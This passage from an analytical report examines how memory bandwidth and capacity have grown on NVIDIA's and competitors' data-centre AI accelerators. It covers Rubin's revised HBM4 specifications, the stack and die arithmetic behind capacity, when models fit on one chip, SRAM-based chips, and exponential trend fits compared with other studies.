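| B200 to Rubin | 22 | 2.40 | 1.00 × 2.40 | 1.4 |

Each of the last three processor generations more than doubled bandwidth in about two years, and each was 1.4 years ahead of the trend. By this measure, Rubin's jump is no larger than the B200's. Rubin stands out in the list of products because its predecessor, the B300, was a refresh that added memory capacity and arithmetic speed but no bandwidth.

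In November 2019 NVIDIA announced the V100S, a refresh of the V100 with 1,134 GB/s of memory bandwidth. This split the 1.73-fold increase from the V100 to the A100 into two smaller steps, of 1.26 and 1.37.

A refresh smooths growth less when it comes shortly before the next generation. NVIDIA announced the H200 twenty months after the H100 and only four months before the B200, so customers who followed the announcements saw two increases close together after a long wait. The B200 appears 1.7 years ahead of trend in the list of all products because the formula subtracts only the four months since the H200.

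Three leads of the same size in a row also mean that a trend starting in 2007 is too slow for recent chips. AI Impacts' rules require a steeper trend after two fast values. Bandwidth grew by about 35% a year from the P100 to the B200, and Rubin is 1.1 years ahead of that trend.

### Rubin's three bandwidths

NVIDIA gave Rubin three different bandwidths in nineteen months.

| Date | Bandwidth per GPU (TB/s) | Data rate per pin (Gbit/s) | Step over the B200 | Years ahead of trend |
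|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 | 6.3 | 1.63 | 0.0 |
| January 2026 | 22 | 10.7 | 2.75 | 1.8 |
| October 2026 | 19.2 | 9.4 | 2.40 | 1.4 |

All three rows count the time up to January 2026, so that only the bandwidth differs.

The first figure comes from GTC, NVIDIA's developer conference, where the company presented its plans for 2026 and 2027. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) reported that Rubin would move to HBM4 but keep the B300's 288 GB of memory. The planned 13 TB/s is almost exactly what Rubin's memory would deliver at 6.4 Gbit/s per wire, the speed in JEDEC's preliminary specifications. NVIDIA planned to double the number of wires and run each one about a fifth slower than on the B200.

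JEDEC's final standard, published a month later, allowed 8 Gbit/s, enough for 16.4 TB/s with Rubin's eight stacks. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that NVIDIA asked memory makers for speeds well above the standard to catch up with AMD's next accelerator. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026), NVIDIA first asked for 9 Gbit/s and later for 10 to 11.

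At CES in January 2026, NVIDIA presented Rubin with a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s. TweakTown describes this as 10% more than the figure from the previous year's GTC, but that figure was 13 TB/s, which makes the increase 69%. A 10% increase would fit an intermediate target of about 20 TB/s.

The memory makers had trouble delivering these speeds. In February, Chu and colleagues expected the first shipments to have closer to 20 TB/s. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* gives the same estimate and puts the data rate at roughly 10 Gbit/s. NVIDIA did not change its documents until the autumn. HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) compares the June and October versions and shows that the listed bandwidth for a module with two Rubin GPUs fell from 44 to 38.5 TB/s.

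NVIDIA's current specification page lists 288 GB of HBM4 and 19.2 TB/s for each Rubin GPU. The Russian trade site ServerNews gives the corresponding data rate as 9.375 Gbit/s in *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026). That rate is 13% lower than in January but still 17% above JEDEC's limit.

NVIDIA told the news site Wccftech that the earlier figures were preliminary targets and that the new ones reflect what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). NVIDIA added that outside benchmarks of Rubin had used the production specifications all along. The statement, as TecStudio quotes it, does not mention the memory makers, but their difficulties are still the most likely explanation for the lower figures. Stacks from the same production line differ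 in the speed they can sustain, and a lower requirement allows more of them to pass.

The cut was deeper for servers with eight GPUs. Their total bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB/s and their memory from 2.3 to 2 TB, according to ServerNews. Each GPU now has about 16 TB/s, 2.1 times what the B200 has in the same kind of server. Seven 36 GB stacks per GPU, running at about 9.1 Gbit/s per wire, would account for both reductions, though other arrangements might too.

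NVIDIA had earlier revised the H100's bandwidth between announcement and sale, from 3 TB/s to 3.35 TB/s. Rubin's revision shows why announced values are risky for measuring steps, since the chip was exactly on trend by its first specification but almost two years ahead by its second.

### Rubin's step compared with 2016

The P100 had 2.54 times the bandwidth of the K40 after 2.4 years. Rubin has 2.40 times the bandwidth of the B200 after 1.8 years. Rubin's gain was faster, but Rubin is only 1.4 years ahead of trend, compared with 2.1 for the P100, because the trend had steepened from 23% to 32% a year. Against a 23% trend, Rubin would be 2.4 years ahead.

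Rubin's lead also depends on the date chosen for it. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that production was ramping up, and TecStudio dates the first shipments from full production to October. Using the October date reduces the lead to 0.6 years, but comparing announcement dates is fairer because the other GPUs also reached customers months after they were announced.

In the first step, in 2016, NVIDIA switched to a new kind of memory with far more but slower wires. For the second, Rubin, the memory makers doubled the number of wires in a technology they had been producing for more than a decade and raised the data rate per wire by a fifth. Without the additional wires, each wire would have had to carry almost 19 Gbit/s to reach the same bandwidth.

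Nearly half of Rubin's step came from competition. NVIDIA's March 2025 plan already doubled the number of wires and would have raised bandwidth by a factor of 1.63. After seeing what AMD was planning, NVIDIA sought a higher data rate, and the increase from 6.3 to 9.4 Gbit/s raised bandwidth by a further factor of 1.48.

### Whether other makers step at the same time

AMD's counterpart to Rubin, the MI455X, also uses HBM4 and has a bandwidth of 19.6 TB/s, according to TweakTown. It has twelve stacks running at about 6.4 Gbit/s per wire, while Rubin has eight at 9.4 Gbit/s. Every HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, so its height affects capacity and does not explain this difference, although TweakTown attributes it to NVIDIA's stacks having eight dies each and AMD's twelve. NVIDIA's 36 GB stacks are also more likely to contain twelve 3 GB dies. After the October cut, Rubin's bandwidth is about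 2% below AMD's figure, so NVIDIA did not get the lead it had pushed its suppliers for.

AMD's previous top accelerator, the MI355X, appeared in June 2025 with 8 TB/s from eight stacks of HBM3E, the same combination as in the B200. The MI455X has 2.45 times that bandwidth, an increase almost identical to NVIDIA's. The bandwidth of Google's TPUs grew less regularly. Google announced the v5p in December 2023 with 2.8 TB/s and Ironwood in April 2025 with 7.4 TB/s, a factor of 2.7 in sixteen months. Google had been far behind for years, but by the middle of 2025 the three companies' best chips were within 8% of one another in bandwidth.

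These companies depend on the same three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so they get each generation of HBM at about the same time. They differ in how many stacks they use, how fast they run them and when they release their chips. As a result, one company's chip can have a bandwidth between those of two successive chips from another. AMD's MI300X, released in December 2023, has 5.3 TB/s, more than NVIDIA's H200 and less than its B200. If we include the MI300X, the B200 raised the highest available bandwidth by a factor of 1.5 rather than 1.67.

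A change in the standard does not smooth growth in this way, because the additional wires become available to everyone at once. NVIDIA and AMD both went from 8 TB/s to more than 19 TB/s with HBM4, and neither sold a chip with a bandwidth in between. The 2026 step is smaller than the 2016 step for NVIDIA's customers, but larger for the industry as a whole. The P100 had only 1.43 times the bandwidth of AMD's Fury X, while Rubin has 2.4 times the highest bandwidth of any earlier GPU.

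### What comes after HBM4

The next version, HBM4E, keeps the 2,048 wires and raises the data rate of each. Samsung delivered stacks with twelve memory dies to customers in May 2026, and SK Hynix has produced samples that run at 16 Gbit/s per wire. Eight stacks at that speed would supply about 33 TB/s, 1.7 times Rubin's bandwidth. Actual products may well run slower, as they did with HBM3E.

NVIDIA's March 2025 plan for Rubin Ultra, a GPU due in 2027, included four processor dies and sixteen stacks of HBM4E, with 1 TB of memory in total. NVIDIA's bandwidth figure for a system of 144 such GPUs works out to about 32 TB/s per GPU. That would be 1.67 times Rubin's bandwidth, and all of the increase would come from the additional stacks. Each wire would run at only 7.8 Gbit/s, and bandwidth per processor die would fall from 9.6 to 8 TB/s.

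NVIDIA may change the plan because of the current memory shortage. It is reportedly testing versions with as little as 192 GB and with HBM4 in place of HBM4E (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*). A version with fewer stacks of HBM4 could have less bandwidth than Rubin itself.

In July 2026, JEDEC published SPHBM4, a variant of HBM4 that goes back to fewer and faster wires. It uses the same memory dies but connects each stack to the processor with 512 data wires. Each wire has to carry 32 Gbit/s to match a standard HBM4 stack running at 8 Gbit/s per wire. This design lets manufacturers place the stacks on an ordinary package base and save the cost of the silicon interposer. SPHBM4 might bring HBM's bandwidth to cheaper chips, but it does not raise the maximum bandwidth.

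NVIDIA is also designing part of the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* describes a custom version of the base die at the bottom of a stack. NVIDIA promises up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E, which is about one year of growth at the recent trend. The custom die also frees space on the processor, where the memory-control circuits normally sit. NVIDIA announced it in August 2026 for companies that build their own chips to connect with NVIDIA's systems. Tom's Hardware stresses that it does not replace standard HBM.

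## Jumps in memory capacity and the trade between capacity and bandwidth

Memory capacity has grown in larger jumps than bandwidth, and often at different times. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but no more bandwidth. Rubin has the same 288 GB of memory as the B300, with 2.4 times the bandwidth. Capacity and bandwidth don't always rise together because manufacturers change different parts of the memory to increase each one.

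### Dies, stacks and the capacity formula

The capacity of an accelerator with HBM is the product of three whole numbers, converted from gigabits to gigabytes:

capacity (GB) = number of stacks × dies per stack × gigabits per die ÷ 8

The P100 has four stacks of four dies, and each die stores 8 gigabits (1 GB), for a total of 16 GB.

The capacity of each die, the number of dies per stack and the number of stacks can't rise by just a few percent. NVIDIA's GPUs have used dies of 8, 16 and 24 gigabits, in stacks of four, eight or twelve. Going from eight dies to twelve adds 50%, and so does going from 16 gigabits to 24. A ninth stack on a GPU with eight would add only 12.5%, but it would need its own space beside the processor. Bandwidth also depends on the data rate per pin, which engineers can raise a little at a time, but capacity has no such factor.

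Each increase in capacity is also hard to make. HBM and GDDR are both types of DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. DRAM makers once increased the number of bits per unit area 100-fold every decade, but *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) puts the gain over the latest decade at only a factor of two. HBM dies also need room for their vertical connections, which makes them about twice as large as ordinary server memory dies of the same capacity. Taller stacks are difficult because the manufacturer has to align every die with thousands of connections. Patel and colleagues estimate that HBM costs at least three times as much per gigabyte as server memory and makes up half or more of the H100's manufacturing cost.

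### From 16 to 288 GB

| GPU | Announced | Stacks in use | Dies per stack | Gigabits per die | Capacity (GB) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | |
| V100 | May 2017 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | nothing |
| V100 32 GB | March 2018 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 32 | taller stacks |
| A100 40 GB | May 2020 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 40 | one more stack |
| A100 80 GB | November 2020 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 80 | larger dies |
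| H100 | March 2022 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 80 | nothing |
| H200 | November 2023 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 141 | one more stack, larger dies |
| B200 | March 2024 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 192 | two more stacks |
| B300 | March 2025 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 288 | taller stacks |
| Rubin | January 2026 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 288 | nothing |

Capacity rose 18-fold in ten years because the number of stacks doubled and both the dies per stack and the bits per die tripled. Three of the nine later products did not increase capacity, and two doubled it.

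The H200's six stacks hold 144 GB, but NVIDIA lets customers use only 141 GB. The difference is larger in some servers. NVIDIA lists 1.4 TB for a server with eight B200s, or about 175 GB per GPU, and 2.1 TB for one with eight B300s, or about 263 GB per GPU. The unused memory probably allows for small defects.

The longest period without an increase in capacity was the three years from November 2020, when NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs stayed at the 80 GB introduced with the A100 80 GB, although the company announced a 94 GB version of the H100 in March 2023. The H100's switch to HBM3 increased bandwidth but not capacity, because each memory die still held 16 gigabits.

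The second long plateau, at 288 GB, started with the B300 and has continued with Rubin. In September 2024, Patel and colleagues described plans for 32-gigabit dies in 2025, which would have allowed 48 GB per stack and 384 GB on a GPU with eight stacks, but Rubin still uses 24-gigabit dies. ServerNews reports 2 TB for a server with eight Rubin GPUs, slightly less than the 2.1 TB in a server with eight B300s.

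The biggest jump relative to the trend came just before the first plateau. NVIDIA's capacity grew by 29% a year from the C870, which had 1.5 GB in 2007, to the first A100, which had 40 GB. Six months later, the 80 GB A100 doubled that capacity and was 2.2 years ahead of the trend, about the same as the P100's lead in bandwidth. Part of this jump was catching up, since the 40 GB version had been 1.4 years behind. The lead disappeared during the plateau, and the H200 arrived about a year late.

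### Why bandwidth and capacity rise at different times

Adding a memory stack raises both capacity and bandwidth. The other ways of increasing capacity, which are putting more dies in each stack or more bits on each die, do not raise bandwidth. A stack of twelve dies has the same number of data wires to the processor as a stack of eight, and a die with more bits does not send them any faster. Faster wires raise bandwidth without adding capacity.

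Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time a chip needs to read its whole memory once. A longer time means the designers favoured capacity.

| GPU | Capacity step | Bandwidth step | Time to read the whole memory (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M40 24 GB | | | 83 |
| P100 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 22 |
| V100 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 18 |
| V100 32 GB | 2.00 | 1.00 | 36 |
| A100 40 GB | 1.25 | 1.73 | 26 |
| A100 80 GB | 2.00 | 1.31 | 39 |
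| H100 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 24 |
| H200 | 1.76 | 1.43 | 29 |
| B200 | 1.36 | 1.67 | 24 |
| B300 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 36 |
| Rubin | 1.00 | 2.40 | 15 |

Since the P100, every new processor has raised bandwidth more than capacity, and every refresh has raised capacity more than bandwidth. A refresh keeps the old circuits that exchange data with the memory, which limits how much bandwidth can rise, but taller stacks or larger dies can add capacity in the same places. Customers who need capacity therefore see progress in different years from customers who need bandwidth.

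Over longer periods, memory capacity and bandwidth grow at similar rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that both double every 3.29 to 3.41 years, which is growth of about 23% a year. That is slower than the 29.6% a year they found for the bandwidth of NVIDIA's best GPUs, presumably because the lower figure covers the company's whole range of data-centre GPUs.

The switch to HBM reduced capacity. AMD's Fury X had 4 GB, in four stacks of four 2-gigabit dies, while its GDDR5 contemporary, the R9 390X, had 8 GB. NVIDIA's P100 had 16 GB, a third less than the 24 GB version of the M40, which also came with 12 GB. Board designers can double the capacity of a GDDR5 card by mounting packages on both sides of the board, with each pair sharing one set of wires. Early HBM stacks had few dies, the dies were small, and there was room for only four stacks.

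With HBM4, AMD has favored capacity more than NVIDIA has. Its MI455X has twelve 36 GB stacks, for a total of 432 GB, which is 50% more than NVIDIA's Rubin at nearly the same bandwidth.

### When a model fits on one chip

More capacity can make a sudden difference to users because a model either fits in a chip's memory or does not. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 70 GB at 8 bits. The table shows how many GPUs the weights alone require.

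| GPU | Capacity (GB) | GPUs needed at 16 bits | GPUs needed at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| V100 32 GB | 32 | 5 | 3 |
| A100 40 GB | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| A100 80 GB, H100 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| H200 | 141 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 192 | 1 | 1 |
| B300, Rubin | 288 | 1 | 1 |

With 16-bit weights, the model first fits on one GPU with the H200, but with 8-bit weights it already fits on the A100 80 GB, which came three years earlier. Storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 16 usually reduces accuracy slightly, but it lets a GPU hold as large a model as doubling its memory would.

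A single GPU runs a model much more slowly when its memory falls just short of holding the whole model. An H100 can hold 80 GB of the 16-bit model, so it has to fetch the other 60 GB from the server's main memory for every token. This takes almost a second at 64 GB/s, the speed of the H100's usual link to the server. If the whole model fitted in the H100's memory, reading it would take 42 milliseconds.

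Besides the weights, the chip has to store the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in each conversation. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, each token adds about 0.33 MB at 16 bits, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs 2.6 GB. The H200 has 1 GB left after loading the 16-bit weights, enough for about 3,000 tokens. In practice, its operator would use 8-bit weights or a second GPU.

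A modest increase in capacity can therefore have a large effect just above the threshold. With 8-bit weights, an H100 has 10 GB left, enough for three conversations of 8,000 tokens. An H200 has 71 GB left, enough for 27. The H200 has 1.76 times the total memory of the H100 but seven times as much room for conversations.

### How splitting a model softens the threshold

Operators can split a model that is too large for one GPU across several. In a common method, each GPU stores part of every weight matrix and multiplies only by that part. The GPUs then combine their partial results over a fast link before starting the next step.

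Splitting a model across GPUs works well because the results the GPUs exchange are far smaller than the weights they read. When two H100s run the 16-bit Llama 3 model, each reads 70 GB per token, which takes 21 milliseconds. The GPUs normally exchange results twice in each of the model's 80 layers, sending 8,192 numbers (16 KB) each time, or 2.6 MB per token in total. If each of these 160 exchanges takes 10 microseconds, mostly because of the delay in starting a transfer, they add 1.6 milliseconds per token, or about 8%.

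The pair is also faster than one larger GPU with an H100's bandwidth would be, because the two GPUs read their halves at the same time. Crossing the threshold mainly saves money and simplifies the system, since customers who can afford several GPUs can run the model either way.

Splitting larger models across GPUs also makes the effect of capacity more gradual. The language model Kimi K2.5 has one trillion weights, which would take up 1 TB at 8 bits each. Holding them would require thirteen H100s, eight H200s, six B200s or four B300s. Each increase in capacity reduces the number of GPUs needed, but no single increase determines whether the model can run.

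A new threshold does appear when a model no longer fits in the combined memory of the GPUs that share fast links. Beyond that group, GPUs communicate over an ordinary data-centre network. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s per GPU on the fast links and 0.45 TB/s on the network. Many servers have eight GPUs. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, too little for a 1 TB model, while eight H200s have 1,128 GB. NVIDIA's largest Rubin system connects 72 GPUs through fast links and has 20.7 TB of memory, which raises the threshold to models of about 20 trillion weights at 8 bits.

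### Chips that use only on-chip memory

Some designers have given up most of the capacity to get more bandwidth by keeping the model in SRAM, the memory that other processors use for caches. SRAM is on the same die as the arithmetic circuits, in many small blocks that the chip can read at once. But an SRAM cell normally has six transistors, while a DRAM cell has one transistor and a capacitor. Patel and colleagues estimate that SRAM costs at least 100 times as much per byte as DRAM.

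The LPU (language processing unit) is a chip of this kind. The start-up Groq developed it, and NVIDIA now sells the latest version as Groq 3. Wccftech gives its capacity as 500 MB and its bandwidth as 150 TB/s. NVIDIA's *Cloud and Data Center Solutions* lists 128 GB and 40 petabytes per second (PB/s, thousands of TB/s) for a rack of 256 chips, or 0.5 GB and 156 TB/s per chip. The two bandwidths agree if NVIDIA rounded its total, since 256 chips at 150 TB/s each provide 38.4 PB/s.

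Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer. Its WSE-3, from 2024, has 44 GB of SRAM. The table compares these chips with Rubin and with the Rubin CPX, a design NVIDIA announced in 2025 that makes the opposite trade. The CPX is for processing the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little bandwidth, so SemiAnalysis considers expensive HBM wasted on it.

| Chip | Main memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Time to read the whole memory |
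|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 | 21,000 | 2 microseconds |
| Groq 3 | SRAM | 0.5 | 150 | 3 microseconds |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 288 | 19.2 | 15 milliseconds |
| Rubin CPX | GDDR7 | 128 | 2 | 64 milliseconds |

Groq 3 has almost eight times Rubin's bandwidth but less than a five-hundredth of its capacity. The 70-billion-weight model would need 140 Groq 3 chips at 8 bits per weight and 280 at 16 bits, which is more than a whole rack. NVIDIA promotes these racks for use with Rubin GPUs, whose HBM can hold what does not fit in SRAM.

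If SRAM counts as main memory, the first Cerebras wafer was a clear discontinuity. It came out in August 2019 with a bandwidth of 9 PB/s, 10,000 times the V100's. By the method used for NVIDIA's GPUs, that is about 35 years ahead of trend. However, the wafer had the area of more than fifty V100 processors, and the comparison is between its SRAM and the V100's HBM. The V100 also has much faster on-chip SRAM, which its rated memory bandwidth excludes. The wafer reached its full speed only on models that fitted into its 18 GB, so the largest models did not benefit from the jump.

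### Rubin Ultra could have less memory than Rubin

The 1 TB of memory that NVIDIA originally planned for Rubin Ultra would have been 3.6 times Rubin's capacity, the largest step in the series. In June 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) reported that NVIDIA had dropped the design with four processor dies over manufacturing concerns.

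In August, *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* (Liu and Liu) reported that NVIDIA had tested at least three versions of Rubin Ultra, some with less memory than planned, because HBM was scarce. According to Tom's Hardware, the capacities included 192 and 256 GB, both below Rubin's 288 GB. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (Kwon, 2026) adds that some test versions had stacks of eight dies instead of the planned twelve, and that NVIDIA was also unsure how many of the taller stacks would work.

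Eight stacks of eight dies would produce these capacities, 192 GB with 24-gigabit dies and 256 GB with 32-gigabit dies. Such a GPU would use 64 memory dies instead of Rubin's 96, so the same supply of dies would be enough for 50% more GPUs. The GPU could still match or exceed Rubin's bandwidth, because shorter stacks have as many data wires. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that NVIDIA was moving toward stacks of eight dies.

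A cut from 288 to 192 GB would remove a third of the capacity, the same proportion as the drop from the 24 GB M40 to the P100. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, notes that customers might have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models. The trillion-weight model at 8 bits would need six GPUs with 192 GB each, compared with four Rubins. Four GPUs with 256 GB each would still be enough, but they would have only 24 GB left for all conversations together. When Kwon's report appeared, NVIDIA had not settled the specification of Rubin Ultra, which is due in the second half of 2027.

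## How closely bandwidth follows an exponential, compared with FLOP/s and FLOP/s per dollar

The memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's best data-centre GPUs has stayed close to an exponential curve since 2007. A typical GPU is about 20% above or below the curve, which is equivalent to about ten months of bandwidth growth. Arithmetic speed deviates about twice as much from its own curve, but it also grows about twice as fast, so its deviations are equivalent to roughly the same amount of time. Dividing either quantity by the launch price makes the fit considerably worse.

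### Fits to 102 GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential to each quantity by using least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithms of its values. A slope of β per year means the quantity grows by e^β − 1 a year.

They did this for all 102 GPUs and again for 18 of them, the best GPU of each year with a known launch price. "Best" means the highest average peak speed on 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers, so bandwidth doesn't affect the choice. NVIDIA's GPUs had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses their 32-bit speed until then.

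| Quantity | Best GPU per year: growth | R² | All GPUs: growth | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 0.98 | 22.6% | 0.73 |
| Memory capacity | 29.8% | 0.96 | 23.4% | 0.81 |
| Arithmetic speed, 16-bit | 68.7% | 0.98 | 62.3% | 0.91 |
| Arithmetic speed, 32-bit | 57.8% | 0.96 | 51.4% | 0.88 |
| Launch price | 22.7% | 0.97 | 14.8% | 0.54 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 37.5% | 0.93 | 40.8% | 0.90 |
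| Bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | 0.49 | 7.8% | 0.40 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logarithms that the line accounts for, from 0 for none to 1 if every point lies on the line. The 37.5% follows from two other rates in the table. Speed grows by a factor of 1.687 a year and price by a factor of 1.227, so the ratio of speed to price grows by a factor of 1.687 ÷ 1.227, or 1.375.

The fits for all GPUs are looser because NVIDIA sells cheap boards alongside its top models, so bandwidth varies widely within the same year.

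Among all 102 GPUs, bandwidth grew by 26.8% a year for those with HBM and 12.7% a year for those with GDDR. The bandwidth of the best GPUs grew faster than that of either group, at 29.6% a year, because they switched in 2016 from GDDR to HBM, which has higher bandwidth. A single line fitted through the GPUs before and after the switch is steeper as a result, so the switch raises the fitted growth rate and hardly shows up as a deviation from the line.

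Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than bandwidth. The C870 of 2007 could perform 4.5 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory, while the B300 of 2025 can perform about 290 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one. Among the best GPUs, the number of operations per byte read grew by 30.2% a year.

### From R² to distances

R² depends on both the scatter around the fitted line and how much the line rises, so a nearly flat line gets a low R² even if the points lie close to it. The lower R² for bandwidth per dollar (0.49, compared with 0.98 for bandwidth) therefore doesn't by itself show that bandwidth per dollar grew more erratically.

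The typical distance of a point from the line, called the residual, can be worked out from the published figures:

residual = ln(1 + *g*) × spread of years × √((1 − R²) ÷ R²)

Here *g* is the annual growth rate, and the spread is the standard deviation of the release years, about 5.4 years for the 18 GPUs. The first two factors multiply to give the variation due to the trend, and the square root is the ratio of the scatter to that variation. The result is in natural-log units, where 0.1 is a difference of roughly 10%. Dividing it by ln(1 + *g*) converts it to years of growth.

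| Series (best GPU per year) | R² | Residual (log units) | As a percentage | Years of trend | Residual if R² is rounded (log units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 0.98 | 0.20 | 22% | 0.8 | 0.17–0.22 |
| Arithmetic speed, 16-bit | 0.98 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.35–0.45 |
| Arithmetic speed, 32-bit | 0.96 | 0.50 | 65% | 1.1 | 0.47–0.54 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 0.93 | 0.47 | 60% | 1.5 | 0.45–0.49 |
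| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.49 | 0.30 | 35% | 5.5 | 0.30 |

Bandwidth per dollar has a smaller residual than arithmetic speed, even though its R² is much lower. If bandwidth per dollar had grown by 68.7% a year with the same scatter, its R² would have been 0.99.

The last column allows for rounding, since a published R² of 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985. With that allowance, the residuals of bandwidth and 16-bit speed are both between 0.7 and 0.9 years, a range too wide to show which is steadier when measured in years. In percentage terms, bandwidth is clearly steadier.

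These distances also affect the ten-year test for discontinuities. Ten years of trend growth in bandwidth is about 13 times the typical residual, so ordinary variation between chips could not produce a jump that large. For bandwidth per dollar, ten years of trend growth is only 1.8 times the typical residual. If the residuals follow a bell curve, about one GPU in thirty would be that far above the trend line by chance.

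### Where individual GPUs lie

Fitting a line to NVIDIA's specifications for the 18 GPUs reproduces both growth rates, 29.6% for bandwidth and 68.7% for 16-bit speed. The residuals are 0.21 and 0.40 log units, which agree well with the conversion from R². The table shows where eight of these GPUs fall relative to the two lines, where 1.00 means exactly on the line.

| GPU | Year | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Bandwidth ÷ line | 16-bit speed ÷ line |
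|---|---|---|---|---|
| M60 | 2015 | 321 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| P100 | 2016 | 732 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| V100 | 2017 | 900 | 1.04 | 2.56 |
| V100S | 2019 | 1,134 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| A100 80 GB | 2020 | 2,039 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| H100 | 2022 | 3,350 | 1.06 | 1.48 |
| B200 | 2024 | 7,700 | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| B300 | 2025 | 7,700 | 1.12 | 0.70 |

The P100 is 9% above the bandwidth line. The largest deviation is that of the previous board in the series, the M60, which has two GPUs with a combined bandwidth 38% below the line. In this series, the jump in 2016 therefore mostly makes up for the M60's low bandwidth in 2015. But the P100 is about two years ahead of a trend fitted only to the boards up to the K40.

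A single line could also hide a lasting change in the growth rate. Fitting separate lines to the two periods gives growth of 25% a year from 2007 to 2015 and 33% a year from 2016 to 2025. The lines are only about 9% apart in 2016, so the fitted trend steepens there with almost no jump. However, using two lines only reduces the typical residual from 0.21 to 0.19, and with 18 points, chance could easily produce that improvement. The data are compatible with faster growth since HBM arrived, but they don't establish it.

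The series also includes only one GPU per year, so if NVIDIA releases two improvements in one year, it omits one of them. It doesn't record how many months customers waited.

### Why other studies found slower growth

Two older studies, often cited for the claim that bandwidth lags behind arithmetic, give bandwidth growth rates below 29.6% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023. It found that bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years (with a range of three to five years), or grew 18% a year, while arithmetic speed on 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years.

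The difference comes from the choice of chips rather than the shorter period, since the bandwidth of NVIDIA's best GPUs also grew 29% a year from 2011 to 2023. Epoch AI included accelerators that researchers commonly used in machine learning experiments, such as gaming cards and other boards with GDDR, so its trend describes an average accelerator of each year, not the fastest. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth doubled every 3.4 years across all 102 GPUs, which is within Epoch's range, and every 2.7 years for the best GPUs, which is outside it.

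Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that, over about twenty years, the memory bandwidth of server hardware grew by a factor of 1.6 every two years (26% a year), while peak arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 3.0 every two years (73% a year). Over the whole period, bandwidth grew about 100-fold and arithmetic speed about 60,000-fold.

Gholami and colleagues measured arithmetic speed relative to the R10000, a general-purpose processor that researchers used in 1998 to train an early handwriting-recognition network, so their arithmetic trend includes the one-time gain from switching to AI accelerators. Their bandwidth trend follows successive generations of memory rather than one company's GPUs.

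Two papers from 2026 give growth rates close to that of the best GPUs. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of whether remote servers could steer cars, finds that bandwidth grew about 31% a year from the A100 to the B300 and arithmetic speed about 64%. Ma and Patterson report that the bandwidth of NVIDIA's GPUs grew 17-fold from 2012 to 2022 and their speed on 64-bit numbers 80-fold. That speed peaked in 2022, the last year of their comparison, because NVIDIA has since shifted chip area from 64-bit arithmetic to arithmetic on narrower numbers.

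| Source | What it covers | Period | Bandwidth growth per year | Arithmetic growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Best NVIDIA GPU per year | 2007–2025 | 29.6% | 68.7% (16-bit) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 22.6% | 62.3% (16-bit) |
| Epoch AI | 47 accelerators used in machine learning | 2010–2023 | 18% | 35% (32-bit) |
| Epoch AI | 1,948 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 21% | 35% (32-bit) |
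| Gholami and colleagues | Server hardware | about 20 years | 26% | 73% |
| *Can the Cloud Drive?* | A100 to B300 | 2020–2025 | 31% | 64% |
| Ma and Patterson | NVIDIA GPUs | 2012–2022 | 33% | 55% (64-bit) |

Arithmetic grows faster than bandwidth in every row. The differences between the bandwidth growth rates compound, so 18% a year gives a factor of 5 in a decade and 33% gives 17. The rates near 30% are the relevant ones for judging whether the bandwidth of the best available chip has grown in steps.

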